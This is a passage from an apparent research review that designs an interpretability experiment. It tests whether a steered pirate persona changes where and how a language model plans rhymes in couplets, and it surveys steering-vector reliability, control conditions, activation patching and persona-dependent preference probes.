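The vector for the human's emotion during the human's turn closely matched the one for the assistant's emotion during the assistant's turn. The two vectors for the listener's emotion also matched each other. But the speaker's and listener's vectors were nearly perpendicular, even for the same emotion. Replacing the names with "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference. So this model's emotion vectors depend on who is speaking at the moment, and neither the Assistant nor the user has a special set. This is evidence that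 the model uses shared machinery for different speakers, although the result covers emotions rather than plans, and the model is closed to outside researchers.

The result also matters for the couplet experiment, because adding a pirate vector to a first line in the user's message may make the user the pirate. A vector built from the model's own answers describes whoever is speaking, which during the user's turn is the user. In a separate test, readings at the token just before the Assistant's reply correlated with the emotion of the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. The researcher can avoid the problem by putting both lines in the Assistant's turn.

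Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a persistent signal of a character's emotion, one that is present even when the character is talking about something else. They trained a classifier on five kinds of dialogue, and on held-out examples it identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the kind. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A pirate vector could also pass a test on held-out pirate answers by picking up quirks of its training data, so the researcher should also test it on pirate text from another source.

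In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined whole personas in Gemma-3-4B. They compared the default Assistant with four role-play personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog named Poppy) and with characters in stories the model wrote. Using sparse autoencoders at layers 9, 17 and 22 of 34, they looked for features that distinguish these settings even when the wording changes, such as from "You are" to "Respond as". At layer 17, this reduced 31,357 active features to 225. They then steered with each feature and had a judge model describe what changed.

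Many of the features changed either tone, for example toward formal or childlike speech, or subject matter, for example toward animals or heavy machinery. At layer 17, role-play used 31 tone features and 12 subject features, but at layer 22 it used 20 tone features and 26 subject features. If this shift happens at the same relative depth in Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, subject features would begin to outnumber tone features between layers 31 and 40. The heads that bring the rhyme to the line break are in layers 28 and 30, so a vector added before them would have to come from layers where tone features are still more common. That would help, but these are counts of features, and one strong subject feature could outweigh many weak tone features.

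The study also gives a reason to choose the speaker carefully. Role-play shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the Assistant at the three layers, while stories shared only 1, 7 and 4. Some of the shared features make a persona admit to being an AI or behave like an Assistant, and from layer 17 on none of these were active in stories. So a model role-playing a pirate is still partly the Assistant, and if its plans match the Assistant's, those shared features could be the reason. A pirate in a story has less in common with the Assistant, so a couplet spoken by one would make a useful extra condition.

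### When steering vectors mislead

The evidence so far depends on the vector reliably doing what its name suggests. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 2 7B with 36 sets of two-choice questions about the model's personality and attitudes. Steering moved the model toward the intended answer on average, but it moved about a third of individual answers the wrong way, and that share ranged from 3% to 50% across the datasets. An average over couplets could hide the same problem, so the researcher should count how many second lines became less pirate-like.

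Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, offer a way to predict which vectors will work. For a vector $\mu$, they compute

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

which divides the squared distance between the two groups' averages by the total variance within the groups. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio correlated with the effect of steering at 0.76. They also generated artificial activations with a known true direction, and there the ratio tracked how closely $\mu$ matched that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91).

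However, a high ratio does not rule out leakage. In the artificial data, the irrelevant features varied at random in both groups. Mentions of ships appear only in the pirate's answers, so they would increase the distance between the groups and raise the ratio.

*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports directions that detect a concept well but suppress it when added to the activations. A rise along the pirate vector is therefore weak evidence that the speaker has become a pirate. The generated text is better evidence, but it does not settle what the vector represents. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found, in two models and five traits, that vectors pointing in clearly different directions could have indistinguishable effects on behavior. Two vectors could therefore make the model speak equally like a pirate even if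 only one of them also represents the sea.

A vector's effect also depends on the kind of text it steers. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for 36 writing styles in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Many lost strength when the task changed from answering simple questions to writing summaries or emails. Rhyme was among the ten hardest styles to produce in both models, which they attribute to rhyme mattering mostly at the ends of lines. A pirate vector built from prose answers may therefore be weaker in verse.

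*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives a more encouraging example of transfer, in models without chat training. Without steering, the average evil score was below 2. A vector for an evil persona, built from descriptions of a character, raised it by 11 points in descriptions, 22 in dialogue and 7 in narration. The vector's effect evidently wasn't limited to descriptions, though it was about three times as large in dialogue as in narration.

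### Six controls

No single control excludes every alternative to a change of speaker. The table lists six, each with the explanation it is meant to exclude.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random vectors of the same length | Any disturbance of this size changes the plan |
| Topic vector without a persona | The subject changes the plan, whoever is speaking |
| Pirate vector without its vocabulary directions | The vector directly favors certain rhyme words |
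| Pirate vector from unrelated questions | The questions introduced the subject |
| Two pirate vectors from separate data | The change depends on quirks of one dataset |
| Matched persona prompt | The change is a side effect of steering |

Random vectors are the easiest control to run. If the pirate vector is no different from 19 random ones, it has a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest change in the plan. The researcher should measure a specific change, such as the rise in plans for "fight", because random vectors can disturb a model a lot without any visible effect. Turner and colleagues found that a random vector changed the next-word probabilities more than an anger vector of the same length, yet the text looked normal. They also found that changing the activation at the last token of a prompt reliably broke the syntax. If the couplet prompt ends at the line break, the researcher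 can use the random vectors to check whether steering there does similar damage.

But random directions mostly miss the ones the model uses. A harder control mixes the pirate's and the Assistant's answers, splits them into two arbitrary groups, subtracts one group's average from the other's, and rescales the result to the length of the pirate vector. The resulting direction comes from real text but doesn't represent a consistent speaker.

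The topic vector is the most direct test for leakage. To build it, the researcher has the Assistant write about ships and storms in its normal voice, then subtracts its average activation on other subjects from its average activation on this writing. The vector's strength should be set so that it increases nautical words in prose as much as the pirate vector does. If it also changes as many plans from "me" to "sea", the subject is enough to explain the change. If it changes far fewer, the pirate persona contributes something more.

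To remove vocabulary directions, the researcher collects the unembedding directions of the possible rhyme words as the columns of a matrix $U$ and computes

$$v' = v - U(U^\top U)^{-1}U^\top v$$

The new vector is perpendicular to all of them, so it no longer directly raises the scores of "sea" and "fight". *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proposes this kind of projection for a related problem in logic tasks, where a vector meant to capture better reasoning may capture only a preference for one answer label.

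The projection works best against effects at the last token before the rhyme. In the middle of the network, the model may represent the idea of the sea along a different direction from the one that produces the word "sea", and later layers can turn the first into the second. If steering stops at the line break, the vector never acts directly on the rhyme word, so the topic vector is the more informative control.

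Subbiah and colleagues built their vectors from unrelated questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, so that the vectors would not depend on content. That works for a style such as formal writing, but a model answering as a pirate may describe drinking the coffee on deck. It is safer to have the model restate the points in the Assistant's answer as a pirate, then discard versions that add ships. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) took a similar precaution for personality traits, using 200 sentence pairs per trait, matched in length, topic and syntax.

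The two pirate vectors should come from different prompts and different subjects, for example one from a pirate at sea and one from a retired pirate running an inn. If both vectors then produce the same change in the plan, that change is less likely to depend on either subject. Using separate data alone is a weaker test. Braun and colleagues found that repeated samples of 200 to 500 examples gave almost identical vectors, with a cosine similarity above 0.99, so two halves of a large set of pirate answers would agree even if both were full of mentions of ships. When they kept the examples and changed the form of the prompt, the similarity ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

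*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a way to compare the effects of steering vectors. A judge model reads steered and unsteered responses to many instructions and names the most prominent concept that steering added to each response. The more similar these concepts are across instructions, the higher the vector scores for purity. A vector that always adds mentions of ships would also score as pure, so the researcher has to read the concepts as well as the score.

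The matched persona prompt lets the researcher compare the vector with the ordinary way of making a model talk like a pirate. The researcher first adjusts the steering strength until the judge rates the steered lines about as pirate-like as the prompted ones, though this may not be fully possible. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports that prompts beat every steering method on AxBench, scoring 0.97 against 0.78 for the best vectors in Llama-3.1-8B. If both methods change the plan in the same way, the change is unlikely to come from an unnatural activation or from the word "pirate" in the prompt. It could still come from sea-related content that both methods introduce.

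### Where character and subject matter overlap

A researcher can measure how far the two separate by having both speakers write about both subjects. Let $a_{PS}$ and $a_{PO}$ be the pirate's average activations on the sea and on other subjects, and $a_{AS}$ and $a_{AO}$ the Assistant's. The speaker vector is then

$$v = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_{PS} - a_{AS}) + (a_{PO} - a_{AO})\big]$$

Each bracket compares the two speakers on the same subject, so the subject cancels as long as it adds the same thing to both. The difference between the brackets,

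$$i = (a_{PS} - a_{AS}) - (a_{PO} - a_{AO})$$

shows whether that assumption holds. If $i$ is short compared with $v$, being a pirate is nearly the same direction on any subject. If the two are similar in length, there is no single pirate direction for the experiment to use.

The features Danilov and colleagues found suggest that the separation between speaker and content will be incomplete. Their dog persona involved features for dogs, and it is hard to see how it could have been a dog without them. Similarly, a pirate persona without ships, money or fighting may have little left but rudeness and an accent. If a pirate prefers "fight" to "night" because pirates like fighting, it is partly a matter of definition whether the speaker or the subject changed the plan. A librarian persona that differs from the Assistant mainly in manner would raise this question less often, but would also be less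 likely to change the plan.

Choosing first lines by their rhymes can narrow the problem further. Some first lines allow a nautical rhyme, such as "sea" after "free". Others mostly allow rhymes with no special link to pirates, such as "stair" or "hair" after "chair". If the pirate vector changes plans in the second group more than random vectors do, nautical vocabulary cannot be the reason. If it changes plans only in the first group, it has probably changed the content and not the speaker.

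## Patching between persona conditions to find where the plan is computed

Once a persona vector has passed these checks, the researcher can run the same couplet prompt twice, first with the Assistant as the speaker and then with the pirate. A probe may show that the two runs differ at the line break. The researcher has to exchange activations between the runs to find out whether that difference affects the ending, and whether one speaker's plan works in the other speaker's run.

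### Three runs and a recovery score

A patching experiment needs three runs: the donor, the receiver, and the receiver again with an activation copied from the donor. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives an example in which the donor prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the receiver prompt is "The Colosseum is in". If the patch makes the receiver answer "Paris", the copied activation carried information that the answer depends on.

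To put the result on a scale, researchers often use logits, the raw scores that a network gives each possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, define a recovery score

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{base}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{donor}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{base}}}$$

where LD is the difference between the logits of two candidate answers and "base" is the receiving run without the patch. For the couplet, LD could be the logit of "fight" minus that of "night", measured just before the last word. If it is −2 for the Assistant, 3 for the pirate and 0.5 for the Assistant after the patch, then R is 2.5 / 5, or 0.5. A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it reproduced the donor's preference in full.

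The runs may produce different words before the rhyme. The researcher can give every run the same words up to the last one and read the logits there, but this fixes the words that backward planning would change. Alternatively, the researcher can let the model write freely and measure the share of lines ending in "fight" instead of LD. This is closer to the real behavior but less sensitive, because a patch can make "fight" more likely without changing the ending. Probabilities can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value.

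R becomes unstable when the donor and the base are close together. If the pirate barely prefers "fight", the denominator is near zero and a little noise produces a very large score, so the researcher should also report the raw differences.

A patch can also score well by breaking the model. Suppose LD is −3 in the receiver and 3 in the donor. A patch that wrecks the model's processing may leave "night" and "fight" equally unlikely, which makes LD 0 and R 0.5 even though the model is about to write gibberish. Thavarasa and Sukumar screen for this by counting a changed answer only if the two candidates together have at least 30% of the probability. With this screen, replacing the activation with a random vector of the same length changed only about 2% of answers. Couplets allow more than two endings, so the researcher would have to add up the probability of all suitable rhymes and check that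 the line is coherent.

Control donors are another safeguard. Ma and Rui replaced the activation at the rhyme word with zeros, or with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather. With either control, the rate at which the models produced the donor's rhyme was near zero, averaged over all prompt pairs. With genuine patches, that rate peaked at 90% in Qwen3-32B and 96% in Gemma-3-27B, but these figures are for the "fright" and "fear" pair alone.

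### How a persona affects an answer

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, used the method to trace a persona's influence on multiple-choice answers. Their main model was the chat-trained Llama 3.2 1B, and they repeated the layer-level experiments on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The system prompt was "You are a good student", with "good" replaced by other words to make 16 personas:

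| Category | Words |
|---|---|
| Racial | Asian, Indian, African, British |
| Color | White, Black, Brown, Yellow |
| Positive | good, intelligent, bright, sharp |
| Negative | bad, dull, stupid, dumb |

Each word is one token, so any two of these prompts differ at a single position. Poonia and Jain also used a base prompt, "You are a helpful assistant". The model answered about 14,000 MMLU questions. Every prompt ended with "The best answer is", so the next token was the model's chosen letter.

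The personas had very little effect. On average, the model gave the correct letter a probability 0.0027 lower under negative personas than under positive ones. With so many questions, even this small difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001). The racial and color words showed no consistent pattern.

For the patching, Poonia and Jain chose ten pairs of personas. In each pair they kept only the questions that the first persona answered correctly and the second got wrong, which left between 71 and 300 questions per pair in the 1B model. They copied activations from the first persona's run into the second's and measured

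$$\Delta_r = \big[l_{\text{correct}}(P) - l_{\text{correct}}(C)\big] - \big[\bar{l}(P) - \bar{l}(C)\big]$$

where $l$ is a logit, $\bar{l}$ the average over the four letters, $P$ the patched run and $C$ the same run without the patch. A patch that raises all four letters equally scores zero.

In all ten pairs, patching had the largest effect in the MLP blocks of layers 1 to 3, which process each token separately, and in the attention of layers 9 to 11. Patching the first MLP block only at the persona token worked nearly as well as patching it at every token, but in later blocks, patching that token soon stopped making a difference. The early blocks had no direct effect on the output, so their influence must have passed through later layers. Poonia and Jain infer that the early MLP blocks turn the persona word into a richer representation, which the middle attention layers then use. Some attention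 heads in the 1B model support this inference. They gave extra attention to racial words, but much less once early activations from the "good" run replaced those from the "Asian" run. The 3B model gave similar results. The Qwen model also showed large effects in its 18th MLP block and first attention layer, which Poonia and Jain don't explain.

The result for the early blocks partly follows from the method. The prompts differ only in the persona word, and overwriting what the first block computes from that word is close to changing the word itself. Zhang and Nanda also note that the first MLP block in GPT-2 strongly affects the output whatever the task. The result for the middle attention layers is more informative, because information about the persona has to move from the system prompt to the end of the text.

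The choice of questions raises another doubt. In the "good" and "bad" pair, the model answered 272 questions correctly only as the good student and 245 only as the bad one, a net advantage for the good student of 27 questions, or 0.2% of the total. Any small change in the prompt could probably have changed the answers to many of the 272. If so, the patches traced the effect of a small prompt change more than a difference in how the two students reason.

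Even without these doubts, the study would only locate a persona's influence on answers. The answer letter is the next token, so the model has nothing to plan. The results don't show where a model would store a rhyme for a line it hasn't written yet, or whether a persona would change it.

### Matching tokens, mixed activations

Poonia and Jain needed one-token personas because patching copies an activation to the matching position in another run. A description such as "You are a pirate with thirty years at sea" has more tokens than "Respond as yourself", so every token after it shifts to a later position. The researcher can still pair the line breaks in the two prompts, but "sea" has no counterpart in the shorter one, so the researcher can't patch a layer at all tokens at once.

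Steering removes this problem because both runs contain the same tokens up to the line break, so every activation in one run has an exact counterpart in the other. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) use this in *What Drives Representation Steering?* to study vectors that make a model refuse or accept requests. Their donor and receiver are the steered and unsteered runs of one text. These runs are identical before the steering layer, so the search starts at that layer. The texts diverge once the model starts to write, so Cheng and colleagues feed one run's response to both. In the couplet experiment, that step is necessary only for patches inside the second line.

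The disadvantage is that a steered activation contains the steering vector. Let A be the Assistant's run, P the pirate's, and $s$ the layer where the vector enters. The residual stream is a running sum, so at a steered token in a later layer $\ell$

$$h^P_\ell = h^A_\ell + \alpha v + r_\ell, \qquad r_\ell = \sum_{k=s+1}^{\ell}\big[(a^P_k - a^A_k) + (m^P_k - m^A_k)\big]$$

The term $r_\ell$ is the model's response to the vector, meaning all the changes the vector causes in what the attention and MLP blocks write. It is zero at the steering layer. In later layers, it may include a plan for "fight", mixed with the pirate's vocabulary and manner.

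A plain patch copies the whole sum. If the Assistant's second line then ends in "fight", the pirate's plan may have caused it. But the persona may also have reached later tokens from the line break and led the model to produce "fight" there without a plan.

### Taking the plan without the persona

Subtracting $\alpha v$ from the donor's activation removes the vector but leaves the persona's share of $r_\ell$. As with the probe's offset, the researcher can estimate that share from unrhymed prose, by averaging the difference between the two speakers at line breaks:

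$$d_\ell = \overline{h^P_\ell - h^A_\ell}, \qquad \tilde{h}_\ell = h^P_\ell - d_\ell$$

The shift $d_\ell$ includes the vector and the response it causes at any line break. The researcher then copies the corrected activation $\tilde{h}_\ell$ into the Assistant's run. In the other direction, the researcher adds $d_\ell$ to the Assistant's activation and copies the result into the pirate's run.

Suppose an activation has just two numbers. The first measures how piratical the speaker is, and the second favors "night" if positive and "fight" if negative. The Assistant is at (0, 2). The vector adds (6, 0) and the model's response to it adds (1, −3), so the pirate is at (7, −1). In prose, the total shift is (7, 0). A plain patch inserts (7, −1), which includes both the persona and the plan. Subtracting only the vector leaves (1, −1), which is still slightly piratical, while subtracting the prose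 shift leaves (0, −1), which is only the plan.

The correction assumes that the persona shifts activations equally in prose and verse. If the shift is larger in verse, some of it remains after the subtraction. A judge model can check for this by rating the patched lines, which should not sound more like a pirate than the Assistant's usual ones. As with the probe, the subtraction can also remove part of a real change in the plan.

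The researcher can avoid most of the problem by patching the outputs of attention heads. In Gemma-3-27B, five heads bring the rhyme to the line break, and Ma and Rui found that patching MLP blocks there moved no rhymes at all. Copying only those five outputs from the pirate's run leaves behind the vector in the donor's residual stream. But if the vector was on at "fright", the heads will have copied some of it from there. Cheng and colleagues show that a steered head's output contains a separate term for this,

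$$c\,(v \odot \gamma)\,W_{OV}$$

where $\gamma$ holds the layer's normalization weights, $W_{OV}$ converts what the head reads into what it writes, and $c$ is a positive number that depends on the steering strength and on the activations. The direction of the term depends only on the vector and the head, so the researcher can calculate it and subtract it.

Steering seems to depend heavily on this direct copy. In three models, removing it from all heads weakened steering by 47% on average. Freezing everything that the heads copy, which also removes the indirect effects, weakened it by 64%, while freezing where the heads attend weakened it by only about 9%. If persona vectors behave like these refusal vectors, a pirate vector applied at the line break but not at "fright" will barely change the five heads' output.

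A third option is to patch only the directions that encode the rhyme. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that separate rhyme families in the Assistant's couplets, the researcher inserts

$$\tilde{h} = h^A + QQ^\top(h^P - h^A)$$

and everything outside those directions stays as it was. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how such a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. One direction may differ between "night" and "fight" runs although no later layer uses it. Another may have a strong effect on the ending but never vary in normal runs. A patch along a mixture of the two picks up the difference from the unused direction and writes part of it into the dormant one. The ending changes, but by a route that the model doesn't normally use. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), researchers disagree about how common this is.

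Thavarasa and Sukumar trained a subspace to swap the answers "dog" and "cat", and it worked on every held-out item. It worked at most 1.3% of the time with "fox" and "owl", so it had captured particular words rather than a general way of choosing between answers. A rhyme subspace should likewise be tested on rhymes that weren't used to build it.

A failed subspace patch is also hard to interpret. In *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), copying whole activations reproduced the donor's behavior almost completely, but adding one average direction reproduced it only partly. The paper's explanation is that an average loses details specific to one prompt, and a preference for "fight" over "night" might be such a detail. The corrected full patch is therefore the better main test. The head patch is a useful check on it because the two corrections rest on different assumptions.

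### Crossing persona with rhyme

Patching detects only what differs between two runs, so swapping activations between the pirate and the Assistant on the same couplet cannot reveal a planner they share. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing "Angela Merkel" with "Joe Biden" in a sentence about who leads which country. Patching then finds the components that deal with the person but misses any that establish the answer is a country. Similarly, if both personas plan "night", a patch between them cannot detect the plan, so the researcher also has to vary the rhyme.

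*Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) provides a template for this. One donor prompt has the model translate a word from German into Italian, and the receiving prompt has it translate a different word from French into Chinese. The output word and its language show whether the copied activation carried the concept, the language or both.

For couplets, the speakers take the place of the languages and the rhymes that of the concepts. Suppose the four unpatched conditions usually end like this:

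| Speaker | First line ends in "fright" | First line ends in "fear" |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | night | near |
| Pirate | fight | spear |

The researcher copies the line-break activation from the pirate's "fear" run into the Assistant's "fright" run. An ending of "spear" would mean the patch transferred the pirate's whole plan. "Near" would mean it transferred only the rhyme sound, and the Assistant still chose the word. "Night" would mean the patch had no effect on the ending. "Fight" would mean it transferred the persona but not the rhyme, a sign that the correction has failed.

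The full design uses four donors for the Assistant's "fright" run, and the same four for the pirate's:

| Donor | Differs from receiver in | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, "fright" | Nothing | Check the software |
| Assistant, "fear" | Rhyme | Confirm the planning site |
| Pirate, "fright" | Persona | Test whether the speaker changes the plan |
| Pirate, "fear" | Both | Test whether the pirate's plan works for the Assistant |

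Copying a run's activation into itself should change nothing. Jacopin confirmed this in all 42 runs of one experiment, and a related check exposed a defect in an earlier version of the code. With steering, the software can also mistakenly apply the pirate vector twice, by inserting an activation that already contains it and then adding it again.

To measure whether the speakers share a site, let $T_{DR}$ be how often a "fear" donor from speaker $D$ imposes its rhyme on the "fright" run of speaker $R$. The ratio

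$$S = \frac{T_{PA} + T_{AP}}{T_{AA} + T_{PP}}$$

compares patches between speakers with patches within one speaker. If $S$ is near 1, each speaker's plan works about as well in the other's run, which indicates shared machinery. If it is near 0 while patches within each speaker still succeed, the planning is speaker-specific. If patches fail even from pirate to pirate, the pirate may plan at another token or layer, or the vector may have damaged the mechanism. The researcher then has to search the other positions before drawing any conclusion.

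A low $S$ can also make the two speakers' plans look more separate than they are. The pirate's plan might use the same code as the Assistant's, but shifted by a constant offset that later layers in the Assistant's run can't handle. The researcher should therefore compare $S$ with and without the correction by $d_\ell$. If the correction restores the transfer, the speakers share the code.

$S$ shows whether the two personas use the same planning mechanism, but not whether the persona changes the plan. To test that, the researcher patches the line-break activation from the pirate's "fright" run into the Assistant's run. If the Assistant's line then ends in "fight" instead of "night", the persona has changed the plan at the line break. If it still ends in "night", even though the pirate's own line ends in "fight", the pirate's preference probably takes effect later or somewhere else.

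### When the two directions disagree

Patching the pirate's activation into the Assistant's run tests whether that activation is sufficient to produce the pirate's ending, and replacing it with the Assistant's activation in the pirate's run tests whether it is necessary. The results can differ if "fight" requires both the plan at the line break and something else in the pirate's run. Inserting the plan into the Assistant's run then doesn't produce "fight", but removing it from the pirate's run changes the ending.

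Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a formula for this dependence. Let $Y(x, M_y)$ be the logit lead of "fight" over "night" in speaker $x$'s run with speaker $y$'s line-break activation. The interaction is

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(P, M_P) - Y(A, M_P) - Y(P, M_A) + Y(A, M_A)$$

Suppose the lead is 3 in the pirate's run, −2 in the Assistant's, and −1 in both mixed runs. Inserting the pirate's activation into the Assistant's run raises the lead by 1 out of 5, so R is 0.2. Inserting the Assistant's activation into the pirate's run lowers it by 4, so R is 0.8. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, 3, so most of the pirate activation's effect on the plan appears only when the rest of the run is also the pirate's.

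That would suggest speaker-specific machinery but not prove it, because large interventions produce interactions anyway. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction can be large only if the patched activation and the rest of the run both change a lot, and that it disappears if the later layers respond linearly. Ranking attention heads by the two kinds of patch gave almost the same order (a correlation of 0.996) when their prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. With prompts that differed more, the correlation fell as low as 0.10. A persona vector changes the whole run, so the researcher should keep it as weak as possible and compare its interaction with that of random vectors of the same length.

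A test for necessity can also miss important components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested an attention head in GPT-2 that helps choose the right name in a sentence. Restoring the head in a run on an altered prompt had an effect of 2.575, which ranked first. Removing it from a normal run had an effect of 0.294, which ranked twelfth. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that take over when others fail, and cite a finding that the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss. Something similar could happen in a couplet, since the model can still attend to "fright" when the plan at the line break is gone.

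### Entry, formation and readout

Suppose that patching the activation at the line break in layer 33 changes the ending. That activation includes the output of every earlier layer, so the change does not show that layer 33 computed the choice of word. It also does not show where the persona affected that choice, or which later layers use the activation.

Thavarasa and Sukumar separated such stages in a simpler task. They gave models the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", eight examples and a new number. Some donors had a different number. Others had the two words in the rule swapped, so a true condition led to "cat". A patch that carried the condition's truth value would then give a different answer from one that carried the output word.

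In Gemma-3-4B, patching the activation at the number had the most effect in layers 14 and 15 and no effect by layer 20. At the last token of the prompt, patches in layers 21 and 22 followed the condition almost perfectly, and from layer 23 on they followed the word. So the model evaluated the condition at one token, passed the result to another and then turned it into an answer. In 17 of 18 combinations of three models and six languages, the signal for the condition met criteria fixed in advance.

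A persona given in a prompt enters the model at the persona token. With steering, the researcher chooses where it enters, so finding the persona at the steering layer reveals nothing new. It is more useful to ask how the persona gets from its entry point to the plan.

A version of Ma and Rui's two-stage patch can help locate where the plan forms. The researcher runs the Assistant with the pirate's activation at "fright" only, records what the five heads send to the line break, and inserts those outputs into an otherwise normal Assistant run. If the ending becomes "fight", the persona had already affected the information coming from the rhyme word. If the ending stays "night", but replacing the whole activation at the line break produces "fight", the persona and the rhyme probably come together at the line break itself. The researcher patches the heads as a group because Ma and Rui found no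 effect from any single head.

Readout is the least certain stage. Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma-3-27B normally uses the rhyme information at the line break or responds to it only when a researcher inserts it. They suggest causal scrubbing, in which the researcher replaces every activation that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant and checks whether the behavior stays the same. To test whether the persona affects readout, the researcher can use the schedule that steers only the second line, although a changed ending could also come from the steering vector acting directly on the last word.

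All of these tests assume that a steered activation resembles one the model could produce by itself, which may not be true. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that patching often creates activations outside the natural range, and steering can have the same problem. In a Llama model, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) measured a normalized effect of 0.82 for a vector that switched the model to another task, but −0.10 for the direction in which the model's activations naturally moved for that task. The vector evidently changed the answer without recreating the model's usual state.

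The couplet experiment can test whether a result is specific to the steering vector by adding a second donor run that uses the matched persona prompt instead, since the patch needs only the activation at the line break. If only the steered donor changes the ending, the experiment has located an effect of the vector, and the model may compute the pirate persona's plan somewhere else.

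## What the closest experiments have found

No published study appears to have steered a persona and read a plan in the same runs. Planning studies vary the rhyme, the token or the model, but keep the same speaker. The nearest exception is *What's the plan?*, which compares base models with their chat-trained versions, whose default speaker is the Assistant. The researchers steered models near the end of a question toward a different answer, such as "heart", and checked whether the article before the answer changed to match. On neutral questions, the steering had a stronger effect in the chat-trained versions. But chat training changes the weights as well as the speaker, so the comparison does not show which caused the difference.

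Other experiments vary the speaker but measure something other than a plan, such as the speaker's preferences, the network's representation of a chessboard, or the final behavior. They still provide evidence about whether different speakers rely on the same mechanisms in the network.

### A preference probe applied to seven speakers

The closest of these experiments uses Gemma-3-27B, the model with the best-documented planning site. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) asked whether personas share one internal representation of what they prefer or each have their own. They showed the model two tasks at a time, from a pool of 6,000 that ranged from math problems to harmful requests, and let it choose which to complete. They used the choices to calculate a utility for each task, a score that predicts which of two tasks the model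 will pick. They trained a linear probe to predict the utility from the activation at the token that closes the user's message. All the training choices came from the default Assistant. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87, or 0.83 if the topic was also new. Gilg and colleagues call the direction the probe learned the preference vector.

They first tested whether the probe's reading changes with the speaker. They prompted the model to play "Damien Kross", a character who enjoys cruelty. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, supplied a response that fulfilled each request, and read the probe at the end of the response. As a control, they trained a second probe on a text encoder, a separate model that converts text into numbers without playing a character. The table shows the average score for harmful requests minus the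 average for harmless ones.

| Probe | Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference probe in Gemma-3-27B | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text-encoder probe | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, the model represents harmful tasks as better, along the same direction it uses for the Assistant's preferences. If the wording of the conversation were enough to explain this, the text-encoder probe's score should also have changed sign, because the encoder processes the same text, including the persona prompt. Its score rose about two-fifths as far but stayed negative, so the wording may explain part of the shift but not the change of sign. A prompt for Aura, a reflective AI character that claims to have feelings, narrowed the gap without reversing it.

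However, Gilg and colleagues found the clean reversal only in Gemma and only at the end of the model's response. At the end of the user's message in Gemma, and at both positions in a second model, Qwen-3.5-122B, the gap shrank toward zero but did not cross it.

A broader test used the own choices of seven personas: the Assistant, the evil persona, Aura, a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian and a slacker. The evil persona's utilities correlate with the Assistant's at −0.146, so a probe that had learned only what the Assistant likes would score roughly that on the evil persona. When Gilg and colleagues applied the Assistant's probe to activations from the evil persona's runs, its predictions correlated with the evil persona's utilities at +0.243. For every other pairing of the personas, the probe's correlation was also higher than the correlation between the two personas'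 utilities.

This is good evidence that the personas share some, but not all, of their preference representation. A correlation of 0.243 explains about 6% of the variance in the evil persona's utilities. The probes are also biased toward the persona they were trained on. Across the 30 pairings that leave out the Assistant, the probes' predictions correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of the persona they were trained on, and at 0.43 with those of the persona whose activations they were reading.

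The couplet experiment could have the same problem. A probe trained on the Assistant's couplets could keep predicting "night" after the pirate's plan had changed to "fight", and the speaker would seem to have no influence. Training on several speakers should help. Gilg and colleagues raised the average correlation on an unseen persona from 0.49 to 0.71 by training on four personas instead of one, with the total number of tasks held at 2,000. A researcher could train the rhyme probe on the Assistant, a librarian and a few others, and leave the pirate out of training so that it remains a fair test.

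### Steering the choices of every persona

Gilg and colleagues also used the preference vector to change choices. In layer 23, they added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other, with a strength of up to 6% of the average activation length. For the Assistant, this moved the probability of choosing a given task from about 0.01 to 0.99. For the other six personas, it moved from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average, and the smallest change for any persona was 0.81. They created the personas with prompts rather than steering. The equivalent in the couplet experiment would be to build a rhyme vector from the Assistant's couplets and show that it also redirects the pirate's rhymes.

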